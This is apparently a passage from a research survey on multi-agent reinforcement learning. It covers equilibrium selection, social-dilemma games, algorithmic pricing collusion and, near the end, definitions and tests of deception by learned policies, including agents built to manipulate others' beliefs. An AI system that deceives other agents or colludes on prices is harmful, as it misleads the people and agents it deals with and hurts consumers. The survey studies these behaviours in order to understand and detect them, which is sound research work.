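Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if the learning rate is below a critical value, the players keep returning to a large set of policy pairs, wherever they start. The set contains every pair in which each policy is a best response to some policy, so it includes all the equilibria. The proof relies on exploration, which can produce any finite sequence of actions by chance. A player may see a long run of rounds in which its opponent appears to follow some fixed policy, and may learn the best response to that policy.

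Meylahn and Schäfer's formula gives a critical learning rate below 0.00002 for every case in their main simulations. Those simulations used learning rates of 0.1 to 0.2, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

They conjecture, but don't prove, that the occupation times converge to fixed shares that don't depend on the starting values. A standard way to prove this requires the process to have a certain smoothness property, and they aren't sure it does.

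The boundary is a heuristic. It assumes that, because the exploration rate is the same in every equilibrium, disturbances are also of similar size. This assumption is rough in the running example. At a learning rate of 0.1, if one Win-Stay-Lose-Shift player twice explores by defecting after CC, in quick succession, the other's entry for cooperating falls from 30 to 29.09, below the 29.2 for defecting. In All-Defect, cooperating looks better than usual only when both players explore at once, and it takes about four such rounds in quick succession to close the gap. All-Defect is therefore harder to leave than its lead of 1.0, compared with 0.8 for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, suggests.

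The argument also leaves out how often the players arrive at each equilibrium. If we ignore exploration, Grim Trigger's smallest lead is 1.0, the same as All-Defect's, but the players in the simulations spent almost no time in Grim Trigger.

### How well the boundary predicts

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. They ran each combination from ten starting tables for 200 million rounds. They tracked five pairs and counted a case as cooperative if the cooperative pairs took up more than half of the time spent in those five. On average, the five pairs accounted for 77% to 90% of all play, depending on the learning and exploration rates.

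The boundary's macro F1 scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.95. An F1 score combines the share of a method's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. The macro score averages the F1 scores for the two outcomes, here cooperation and defection. A perfect method scores 1, and one that always predicts the same outcome scores at most 0.5. Moving the boundary in either direction lowered the score, which is good evidence that the heuristic captures more than a vague tendency.

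The boundary is a less accurate predictor if cooperation means that both players cooperate. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection took up less than half of all rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation took up at least half. Near the boundary, and in the region where it predicts cooperation, there were many rounds in which one player cooperated and the other defected. Meylahn and Schäfer conclude that the boundary marks where defection stops dominating and is a poorer guide to full cooperation.

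In preliminary runs with low learning and exploration rates, starting values still affected the occupation times after 200 million rounds. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore kept both rates at 0.1 or above and the discount factor at 0.85 or below in the main simulations. The running example has a discount factor of 0.9 and an exploration rate near zero, both outside that range, so it illustrates the argument but is not a tested prediction.

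### Learners that explore less when they are doing well

Q-learners usually explore at the same rate however much they earn. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies a rule that makes exploration depend on earnings and selects equilibria differently.

Each player holds a belief about the others' policies and plays an approximate best response to it for many rounds. The player then sometimes tests the belief against what it observed, and draws a new one at random if the belief fails. Even if the belief passes, the player draws a new one with probability $\xi^{f(V)}$, where $V$ is the value the player expects. Because $\xi$ is between 0 and 1 and $f$ is an increasing function, players who expect a higher value explore less.

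Wang and Wu look for the stochastically stable outcomes, where play still spends a positive share of the time as $\xi$ goes to zero. They prove that, under certain conditions, these are approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest $f(V)$ among the players. If all players use the same $f$, the rule selects the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off player, because that player is the most likely to disrupt an equilibrium.

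In the investment game with $f(V)=V$ and $\xi = 0.01$, when only player 1 invests, its expected payoff is 0.5 and it explores after 10% of the tests its belief passes. When each player invests half the time, each has an expected payoff of 1.25 and explores after 0.3% of passed tests. The second arrangement lasts much longer, so the learners should favour it.

In the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 4, Wang and Wu's criterion favours mutual cooperation, worth about 30 to each player, over mutual defection, worth 10. For Q-learners with constant exploration, Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary predicts mostly defection in the same game. The designer of the rule can also favour one player by giving it a function $f$ with lower values. That player then explores more at any given payoff, and the equilibria that remain are the ones that are better for it. The theorem describes the limit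 of very rare exploration, though, and the players may take a very long time to reach those equilibria.

*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the equilibrium players settle on also depends on the learning rule in games of fixed length. When players apply a rule designed for one-round games at each stage, the policies that persist are the kind of equilibrium that the rule favours in one-round games.

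### Gathering and Wolfpack

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating and defecting are equally easy, since each is a single action. In richer games, a player has to learn how to cooperate or defect, and one may be harder to learn than the other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) is an early study of this using deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate Q-values from an image of the player's surroundings. It defines a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game in which cooperation and defection are whole policies and their long-run payoffs form a social dilemma such as the prisoner's dilemma.

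In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, two players move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so its only use is to leave more apples for the player who fires. The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a removal lasted, trained the players for 40 million steps, and counted how often they fired.

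Players learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when being hit removed a player for a long time, and rarely when apples were plentiful. When apples were very abundant, even far-sighted players didn't learn to attack, because one player couldn't collect the apples fast enough for a rival to matter.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When one catches it, each wolf within a set radius earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. Larger group rewards and a larger radius led to more joint captures. Some wolves learned to meet first and hunt together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

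To see what kind of dilemma the players faced, Leibo and colleagues matched policies trained in different conditions against each other and recorded the payoffs. In Gathering, they used peaceful policies from abundant settings as cooperators and aggressive policies from scarce settings as defectors. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, as were some of those in Wolfpack.

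Larger neural networks made players more likely to defect in Gathering and less likely to defect in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that larger networks are better at learning the harder behaviour, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. In Gathering, a defector has to aim at a moving rival, while a cooperator can mostly ignore it. In Wolfpack, players have to coordinate to cooperate, but not to hunt alone.

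The network-size result is more informative about equilibrium selection than the scarcity result, because changing the network alters only the learner, while making apples scarce changes the payoffs and so possibly the equilibria. But the payoff comparisons involve just two kinds of policy, so they don't establish that either kind was an equilibrium of the full game.

### A shared resource

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) followed this up with a larger group and a resource that the players could destroy. Apples are more likely to grow back near other apples. The chance per step is 10% with more than four neighbouring apples, 1% with one or two, and zero with none, so an area that the players strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. A single hit from the beam removes a player for 25 steps.

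A lone learner on a small map came close to the best sustainable policy. A group went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the players were poor harvesters and apples stayed plentiful. They soon stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit. Then, as every player got better at harvesting, the group began to exhaust the apples partway through each episode. At the low point, the players collected less than half as much as when they had moved at random.

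From around episode 1,500, the players learned that removing a rival was advantageous when apples were scarce, and they gradually began to do it when apples were more plentiful too. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, because some players were always out of the game and so fewer were harvesting at once. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the players' final policies were much less sustainable.

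These results support the earlier finding that players learn to attack when resources are scarce. Leibo and colleagues classed firing the beam in Gathering as defection, but that label fits less well in the commons, where firing it helped to preserve the resource and raised the group's total.

The gains weren't always shared equally. When only one of twelve players could use the beam, it learned to guard a small territory, kept the apples there healthy, and earned more than the others, who generally exhausted the rest of the map. When all twelve could use it, earnings were more unequal on maps whose walls made a region easy to guard. On one map where some regions were richer than others, the player that did best early in training stayed ahead. The players had the same abilities and learning algorithm, so in that case an early lead in learning decided who earned the most.

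Perolat and colleagues also compared groups with different numbers of attackers and non-attackers, using policies from late in training. Whatever the others did, a player earned more with an attacking policy, so if these are the only two options, the equilibrium is for everyone to attack. The group's average earnings were highest with seven non-attackers.

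## Why do pricing algorithms learn high prices that nobody programmed?

Two sellers setting prices face much the same choice as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both charge a high price, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Several research groups have trained pricing programs that end up charging high prices, although no one told them to and they can't communicate. Economists usually call this collusion only if the sellers sustain high prices by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. Researchers still disagree about whether the programs do this.

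### Two Q-learners set prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Two Q-learners sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If they charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller 1 sells

$$q_1(p_1,p_2) = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

and earns a profit of $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller. A lower price attracts some of the rival's customers but not all of them, because the products differ.

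If the sellers met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47 and each would earn 0.223. Their joint profit is highest at a price of about 1.93, the monopoly price, where each earns 0.337. If one seller cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.66, it would earn 0.41 and the other would earn 0.20.

Each learner chooses from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It remembers both prices from the last period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and a table of 3,375 Q-values. The discount factor is 0.95. The learners start by choosing prices at random and explore less over time. In the main runs, the chance of exploring falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. A run ends when neither learner's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods.

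Calvano and colleagues measured profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. The gain averaged 0.85 over 1,000 runs. When they varied the learning rate and the speed at which exploration declined, the average stayed between 0.7 and 0.9. The learners settled on constant prices in 64% of the main runs and on repeating cycles in nearly all the others.

### The forced price cut

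To find out why neither seller undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to do so. For one period, they set its price to whatever would earn the most against the rival's current price, then let both sellers follow their learned policies again. The rival cut its price too, and both prices gradually returned to their earlier level. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to punish a price cut temporarily and then resume cooperating.

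In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of trained sellers and found the same pattern. After one seller cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.30 from about 1.78. Both sellers returned to their earlier prices or cycle in 1,006 pairs, after an average of 4.7 periods. The deviating seller gained 0.035 from the cut at first but lost 0.208 in later periods, after discounting. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

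This pattern can arise without punishment, although it looks like strong evidence of it and resembles the brief retaliation between two frozen Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players. Den Boer and colleagues constructed policies that produce the same drop and recovery, and make the cut unprofitable, without being an equilibrium or a punishment scheme. They argue that a proper test has to check every way one seller could deviate, not just a one-period cut.

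### Other ways to arrive at high prices

Banchio and Mantegazza show how learners with no memory of past prices, which therefore can't punish each other, can still cooperate part of the time. Suppose two such learners play the prisoner's dilemma and their Q-values, the estimated values of each action, move together. When both defect, each earns little, and the estimate for defecting falls quickly because they update it every round. Once it drops below the estimate for cooperating, both switch and earn more. Exploration then makes defecting look attractive again, and the process repeats. The estimates reflect what happens when both players switch together, although each controls only its own action.

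Asker, Fershtman and Pakes attribute the high prices to Q-learning updating only its estimate for the price just charged. The estimate for a lower price may be poor because the learner last tried that price when the rival's price was also low. Even if the lower price would now be profitable, its estimate won't change until the learner tries it again. In their simulations, sellers that maximise only current-period profit still end up with high prices. When these sellers also estimate what every other price would have earned, prices fall to the competitive level.

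Abada and Lambin likewise attribute high prices to inadequate exploration. Eschenbaum and colleagues stress that each learner adapts to one particular partner. In machine learning, a model overfits when it works well on its training data but fails on new data. Here, the partner's behaviour serves as the training data.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Learned punishment | No deviation is profitable against the frozen rival. High prices require patience and memory. |
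| Correlated estimation errors | Prices can be high without memory. They fall if learners explore more or update all their estimates at once. |
| Failure to evaluate untried prices | Prices can be high even if sellers care only about current profit. They fall if learners estimate what other prices would have earned. |
| Vanishing exploration | Profitable deviations remain when learning stops. Continued exploration lowers prices. |
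| Overfitting to the training partner | Prices fall when frozen sellers meet new partners. |

Several of these can be true at once. For example, a learner that has stopped exploring will have outdated estimates for the prices it no longer tries, and its policy may work only with the partner that made those prices rare.

### Testing the frozen sellers

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each of their pairs for two million periods and then froze both policies. Their price-based collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The pairs averaged 0.669, or a price of about 1.78.

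They first forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price, typically to about 1.51, and both prices then recovered as they had after a forced cut. Epivent and Lambin had already found this pattern. The rival may still be punishing the other seller, because a rule of punishing any departure from the usual prices would produce the same pattern. But the rival's price cut isn't specifically a response to undercutting.

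The recovery is even less informative, because most pairs of sellers return to their usual prices after any disturbance. When both policies are frozen, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so the sellers must eventually settle into a single state or a repeating cycle, called an attractor. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs there is only one attractor, so the sellers reach it from all 225 states.

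For comparison, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled Q-tables with random numbers. Pairs of sellers using these tables returned to their earlier prices after 70% of forced deviations and took 14 periods on average. Trained pairs returned after 99% and took about five periods. Training therefore makes the recovery faster and more reliable, but sellers that have learned nothing also usually recover.

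A single attractor isn't evidence against punishment either. Two patient Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players also return to mutual cooperation from every state, and they are in equilibrium.

Next, the researchers matched the frozen sellers with opponents that followed simple hand-written rules. One opponent kept its price high until the seller undercut it, then charged the competitive price from then on. Of the 2,048 sellers, 1,577 undercut it within four periods and never restored cooperation. Against nine such opponents, including one that always charged the monopoly price, the sellers' average index was 0.155. Whatever kept prices high in training didn't help the sellers cooperate with a willing opponent.

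Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also compared each seller's reactions with the price that would earn the most in a single period. The average rank correlation was only 0.18, and for some sellers it was strongly negative. This is weaker evidence, because a seller that punishes may deliberately charge a different price. They also wrote two punishing policies by hand, one that forgives and one that punishes permanently. Both fit into a table the same size as the learners', so the learners could have represented a punishment rule even if they didn't learn one.

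### New partners

The re-matching test pairs frozen sellers that have the same algorithm, settings and amount of experience but come from different training runs, so they have never played each other. Across 2,000 such matches, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to an average price of about 1.53. The index fell just as far when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Eschenbaum and colleagues had earlier found a similar drop in a version with 20 prices.

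In the 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues also paired the sellers with new partners but let them keep learning. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Freezing the sellers rules out learning during the new match, and it shows that what they learned earlier does very little to raise profits with a new partner.

The collapse shows that the high prices depend on the particular pair of sellers, but the original policies could still have been an equilibrium. In the investment game, if we match the non-investors from the two one-sided equilibria, both earn nothing, though each was playing a best response to its original partner. To check whether the sellers were playing best responses, we have to calculate what each could have earned against the partner it trained with.

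### The most profitable deviation

This calculation is possible because a frozen rival is part of a fixed environment. Let $f(p_1,p_2)$ be the price that seller 2's policy selects after a period in which the prices were $p_1$ and $p_2$. If seller 1 now charges $a$, its profit and the next state are both known. The most it can earn from here on therefore satisfies

$$V(p_1,p_2) = \max_{a}\Big[(a-1)\,q_1\big(a, f(p_1,p_2)\big) + 0.95\,V\big(a, f(p_1,p_2)\big)\Big]$$

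This is the Bellman equation of an ordinary MDP with 225 states and 15 actions. A computer can solve it exactly in a moment, and the solution accounts for every reaction in seller 2's table.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the best policy would have earned a seller 17.5% more on average than the policy it learned. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were playing a best response. Both sellers were doing so in just one pair, so by this measure almost none of the pairs were in equilibrium.

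The one-period cut can still be unprofitable because the seller then goes back to its learned policy, which may respond badly to the lower prices that follow. The test also covers only one size of cut. Suppose that both sellers charge 1.78 and that the rival reacts to a cut to 1.62 but ignores a cut of one step, to 1.74. The large cut would be unprofitable in the test, but a seller that always charged 1.74 would earn 0.334 per period, almost 4% more than the 0.322 it earned at 1.78.

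Some of the best deviations probably involve more than undercutting. If the rival kept its price at 1.78, the best reply would earn only about 10% more than matching that price. To gain more in such a pair, a seller would first have to get the rival to raise its price and then undercut it.

These results seem to contradict the 2020 study. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their main runs, both sellers played best responses in the states they reached, and that the average seller gave up only 0.2% of its profit. They concluded that even a clever opponent could do little to exploit the learners after training.

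Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 2020 calculation measures what a seller would gain by changing one price and then returning to its own policy. The 2020 paper describes solving a system of linear equations, which fits this reading, because letting a seller choose the best price in every later period would put a maximum into each equation, making it nonlinear. One-step losses can also add up. The average loss in the 2020 study was 1.8% across all 225 states, and at a discount factor of 0.95, losing that much at every step could cost a seller up to 36% in total.

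The training procedures also differed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after a fixed number of periods and restarted play from a random state every 10,000 periods. When they trained five pairs with the stopping rule from the 2020 study and no restarts, the best deviation still gained 10.4% on average. Five pairs are too few to give a precise figure, but the smaller gain suggests that some of the 17.5% came from incomplete training.

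### Why learners miss these profits

As exploration fades, the sellers spend nearly all their time at a few combinations of prices. Their estimates for other states date from early training, when the rival was choosing mostly at random, or are based on only a few visits. The same problem left half of a learner's table out of date in the prisoner's dilemma. A profitable deviation may require several unusual prices in a row, and a seller that explores in 2% of periods would rarely try even two in a row.

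Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reasoned that more prices would spread the same amount of exploration over more states and so weaken coordination. They kept training at two million periods, and the collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. However, more states would also make it harder to learn to punish, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

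Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study the role of exploration in a market where sellers can't punish one another. Each seller estimates demand from its own prices and sales and ignores its rivals' prices. If the sellers keep varying their prices enough, they reach the competitive outcome. If the variation fades too quickly, prices can settle anywhere in a continuous range. In one simulated market, the competitive price is 1.56 and the price that maximises joint profit is 2.08. Of three runs with the same settings, one ended near the lower price, one near the higher price and one in between. Sellers that take rivals' prices into account earn more than those that don't, so Wu and Zeevi don't recommend ignoring rivals as a way to raise prices.

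### The case for learned punishment

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call high prices spurious if the learners are missing a chance to earn more, and genuine if the learners avoid cutting prices because a cut would bring retaliation. They argue that the high prices in their own results are genuine, because the learners price competitively in conditions where punishment couldn't work.

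The 2023 experiment uses identical products with a unit cost of 1 and compares two ways of exploring. With optimistic initialisation, all Q-values start too high. Each price the learner tries yields less than estimated, so the learner lowers that estimate and moves on to another price, until the estimates are realistic. The other method is random exploration that fades over time, as in the 2020 study. When the learners had no memory, those with optimistic initialisation settled on high prices, while those that explored randomly almost always chose 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

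With one period of memory, the optimistic learners charged high prices even when they placed almost no value on the future. The randomly exploring learners did so only when they were patient. At high discount factors they earned over 80% of the monopoly profit, and they retaliated when a rival was forced to cut its price.

The discount factor matters in the 2020 experiment too. Under Grim Trigger, where a single price cut brings back competitive prices forever, the monopoly price can be sustained only if the discount factor is at least about 0.39. The learners' profit gain fell from over 80% to 16% as the discount factor was lowered to 0.35. Below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly, which theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a lower discount factor also makes Q-values change faster, and that this interferes with learning.

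This is good evidence that correlated errors among sellers without memory don't explain the 2020 result, but it is less useful for distinguishing punishment from a convention specific to the pair. Without memory, a frozen seller has one price, so it can neither punish nor follow a convention that depends on past prices. If sellers care only about the present, a one-period price cut is profitable whatever the rival does next, and a learner can easily discover this. The competitive prices in these conditions therefore show only that learners find simple profitable deviations, and patient learners may still miss complicated ones.

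The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation makes the one-period price cut unprofitable, and they call the deterrence incomplete. In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues point out that Grim Trigger also punishes price rises, but find it puzzling that trial-and-error learners would learn to do so.

### Evidence from neural networks

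Most of this work uses Q-learning with tables, which is slow. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained neural networks in the same market with soft actor-critic. This method can set any price in a range, and what it learns about one price also changes its estimates for similar prices. The sellers reached high prices within 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning.

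Frick froze the policies and forced one-period price cuts. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, and in these cases the rival briefly dropped its price, then gradually raised it again. Of these unprofitable cuts, 83% were still unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five periods. The profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

In the one run that Frick maps in detail, the sellers have two attractors. After a small deviation they return to high prices, but after a large one they end up near the competitive price. The outcome therefore depends on what the deviating seller did, unlike in the 914 Q-learning pairs with a single attractor.

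Still, the profit gain averaged only about 30%, and Frick notes that sellers choosing prices at random would achieve about 40%. The share of unprofitable cuts was slightly higher, at 41%, early in training, when prices were still close to competitive. A seller at the competitive price gains nothing from a cut even if nobody punishes it, so this share doesn't measure punishment alone. Frick didn't calculate the best possible deviation for each seller and left re-matching for future work.

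Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, found that some policies trained by Q-learning keep prices high even against a rival that plays the best response to them, because cooperating is the rival's most profitable choice. But they found no pair of policies whose threats were credible, meaning that carrying them out would be the punisher's best option. They suggest that realistic collusion may not depend on credible threats.

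Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) assume the punishment explanation in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*. They reduce a learner's reward when its behaviour after a rival's defection differs from its behaviour after cooperation, and this substantially lowered collusion among Q-learners. The result doesn't confirm the punishment explanation, because the penalty discourages most reactions to a rival's price, including those that maintain a convention specific to one pair of learners.

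### Would rival firms choose these learners?

In most of the experiments, both sellers use the same algorithm with the same settings. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when each firm chooses its own settings to maximise its own profit. The study gave each of two Q-learners 1,000 possible combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor, and simulated all one million pairings for 40,000 rounds. In the only equilibrium between the firms' choices of settings, prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The most collusive prices required the firms to choose their settings jointly.

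Luo and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion than Carissimo and colleagues. They let firms choose among policies that had already finished training, and found equilibria with high prices when the firms had equal costs, but much weaker collusion when costs were unequal. One likely reason the two studies differ is that Carissimo and colleagues count the profits lost while learning, whereas Luo and colleagues treat the initial training as free. If so, the risk of high prices depends largely on whether firms can train their pricing programs in a simulation before using them in a real market.

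### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, who studied German petrol stations. According to Frick's summary, average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. Margins did not change significantly when a station adopted one alone. The rise was gradual, over about two years.

This pattern suggests that the increase comes from algorithms interacting with each other. If the software had simply set better prices for each station, a lone adopter should have benefited too. The slow rise is also consistent with the algorithms, or the people using them, needing time to learn.

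Calvano and colleagues say in the 2023 paper that studies of this kind typically can't identify the mechanism behind the high prices. Firms rarely disclose how their software works, so researchers don't know whether the stations use reinforcement learning. They also can't freeze a station's policy, force the station to cut its price or match it with a different rival. Sales data cover only the prices the stations charged. Learned punishment, a failure to try price cuts and a convention between two neighbours could all produce the same prices for months.

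The timing is also hard to reconcile with the simulations. Frick notes that the stations changed prices about once an hour. Q-learners typically train for 850,000 periods, which would take 97 years at that rate. Neural networks need 50,000, which would still take almost six years. The stations could have started with programs trained elsewhere, but nobody has shown that they did.

### A convention that neither seller carries

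In the 1,024 Q-learning pairs, high prices fall after a cut and then recover, as one would expect in a cartel. But neither seller's policy would produce this behaviour with most other partners. The high prices result from the particular combination of the two sellers' Q-tables.

The sellers' tables come to fit each other because the sellers adapt to each other while they are still exploring. When one seller responds to the other's price in a way that earns both more, both tables record higher values for those prices, and the sellers return to them more often. Combinations that don't fit keep changing until the sellers find one that does, and that combination stays in place when exploration ends. Neither seller needs to represent an agreement or predict what the other would do if it broke one.

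Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare the result to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player is right about what happens in normal play but may be wrong about what would happen if it did something else. A seller's Q-values can be accurate at the usual prices and badly wrong at others, and the errors are never corrected because the seller no longer tries those other prices.

Even the apparent retaliation may be an accident of training. In the self-play study of the prisoner's dilemma, the learners retaliated only because of their starting Q-values, but an outsider who forced a defection would have mistaken the response for a learned punishment.

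A regulator's options depend on how the sellers keep prices high. If each seller had a strategy for punishing price cuts, it would use that strategy in every market it entered, and a regulator could look for it in the program. When the high prices depend on which two sellers are matched, a new competitor or a retrained program can bring prices down, but the sellers may learn to coordinate again. In the 2020 experiment, re-matched sellers that kept learning partly relearned to coordinate within tens of thousands of periods.

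## When does learned behaviour count as deception, and how can reward alone produce it?

Two pricing programs can look like a cartel even if neither would keep prices high against a new rival, and behaviour that looks deceptive can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose an evader steps towards the left door, the pursuer runs left, and the evader escapes through the right door. The evader may have predicted what the pursuer would believe, learned only that stepping left and then going right tends to earn a reward, or stepped left to get round an obstacle. Whether each of these counts as deception depends on the definition.

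### Definitions that don't require a mind

Philosophers have traditionally defined deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to have a false belief. This rules out most animals, so biologists use a functional definition. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) say that deception occurs when a receiver responds to a signal in a way that benefits the signaller, and the situation the signal normally indicates is absent. The response must be one that would suit that situation. For example, a monkey deceives others when it gives an alarm call with no predator present and takes the food they leave behind. A monkey that raises a false alarm by mistake and gains nothing from it has only made an error. Searcy and Nowicki call mental states "largely irrelevant" because the costs and benefits of a false alarm are the same whether or not the caller intends anything.

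In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a more formal version based on probabilities. A signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender sends misinformation systematically and doing so benefits the sender and harms the receiver. The probabilities needn't be anyone's beliefs, and Skyrms points out that even bacteria exchange signals.

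Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, agree that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits its sender, but they reject Skyrms's definition of misinformation. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups and you turn over the third, which is empty. The probability for each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so the probability of something false has risen. Skyrms's definition counts this as misinformation, although you have only learned something true. Fallis and Lewis instead ask whether the probabilities as a whole have moved further from the truth.

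Fallis and Lewis also object to how Skyrms measures benefit, which is to compare the sender's payoff with what it would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of their games, the sender gets 4 from a misleading signal and would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth. But the sender's average payoff in that state is 4.5, and it would get 12 from an uninformative signal. If senders shift towards signals with above-average payoffs, they will send the misleading signal less and less, so its use may be an accident. Fallis and Lewis care about the sender's benefit because it explains why the sender keeps sending the signal, and they don't require harm to the receiver because harm doesn't explain this.

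### Belief and intention in a causal game

Ward and colleagues define deception in terms of belief and intention, both of which they define by behaviour. Their framework is the structural causal game, a diagram of how chance events, decisions and payoffs affect one another. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definitions. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. It intends an outcome if it chose its policy to bring that outcome about, and so would be willing to switch to another policy if the outcome were certain anyway. It deceives another agent about a statement if it intentionally causes the other agent's decision, the other agent falsely believes the statement, and the deceiver doesn't believe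 it.

In their war game, a sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the sender knows which. The sender defends or retreats, and a target sees this move before deciding whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak sender. The sender earns 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

If the target attacks only senders that retreat, a weak sender earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends. If the target were certain not to attack, the weak sender would retreat and earn 3. It therefore defends to prevent the attack. The target holds back but would have attacked if it had observed weakness, so by this definition it falsely believes that the sender is strong. The sender has no belief about its own strength, because it defends whatever it observes. All the conditions for deception therefore hold.

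Fallis and Lewis's accuracy standard gives a different answer. Because the sender always defends, the move gives the target no information. The target should put the chance of weakness at 10% both before and after seeing the move, which is correct on average. The sender has kept the target uninformed, which Fallis and Lewis distinguish from misleading it.

The causal definition also requires less mental sophistication than the word "intention" suggests. The sender has to aim to influence the target's decision, but it doesn't have to aim to change the target's belief. Anything that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects counts as an agent, including a Q-learner that someone retrains.

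### Four tests for a learned policy

These definitions suggest four tests for a learned policy.

1. The behaviour misleads another agent.
2. Its author gains from the other agent's mistake.
3. Learning reinforced the behaviour because of that gain.
4. The author aims at the other agent's false belief.

Functional deception has to pass tests 1 to 3, and intentional deception also has to pass test 4. "Aims" is stricter here than in the causal definition, because the policy must represent what the other agent believes and choose actions for their effect on that belief. *$\aleph$-IPOMDP* (2024) describes agents built to do this. For example, a buyer can model a seller's beliefs and act so that the seller misjudges the buyer's preferences and offers the item the buyer really wants at a lower price.

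| Behaviour | Misleads | Author gains from the mistake | Reinforced for that reason | Aims at the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feint learned by trial and error | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Feint chosen by predicting the pursuer's beliefs | yes | yes | if learning reinforced this kind of planning | yes |
| Learning to stop in front of walls of one's own colour | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Swerving round an obstacle, which the pursuer misreads | yes | yes | no | no |

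Camouflage is in the table because deception may occur without a signal. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, give as examples insects that look like twigs and a sea dragon that looks like seaweed. A predator that takes an insect for a twig is mistaken, whereas a pursuer whose target hides behind a wall is only uninformed. Artiga and Paternotte would also count hiding as deception if its function were to withhold information. Searcy and Nowicki are more doubtful about counting this as deception, and hiding fails the tests above unless it leads the pursuer to a false conclusion.

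Artiga and Paternotte also object to requiring that the deceiver benefit. They imagine an animal that warns of a new predator with the call for an old one. The call misinforms its relatives but helps them escape, while exposing the caller to danger. They would instead ask whether the behaviour has the function of misinforming. This objection matters less for reinforcement learners, because learning reinforces a behaviour only if it raises the learner's own reward. If that reward includes the welfare of others, helping them counts as a benefit to the learner.

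The tests may still be too broad. Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that functional definitions, including Skyrms's, count some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

### Agents without explicit beliefs

A pursuer trained by Q-learning may store only the values of running left and right after each kind of step by the evader. It can still be wrong in the behavioural sense. After a step to the left, it runs left, as it would if it had observed that the evader would take the left door, and it would run right if it had observed that the evader would take the right door. The step can't mislead a pursuer that runs left whatever the evader does.

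This is harder to check in practice because a trained network may have no input for the evader's true route, and retraining it with one would produce a different pursuer.

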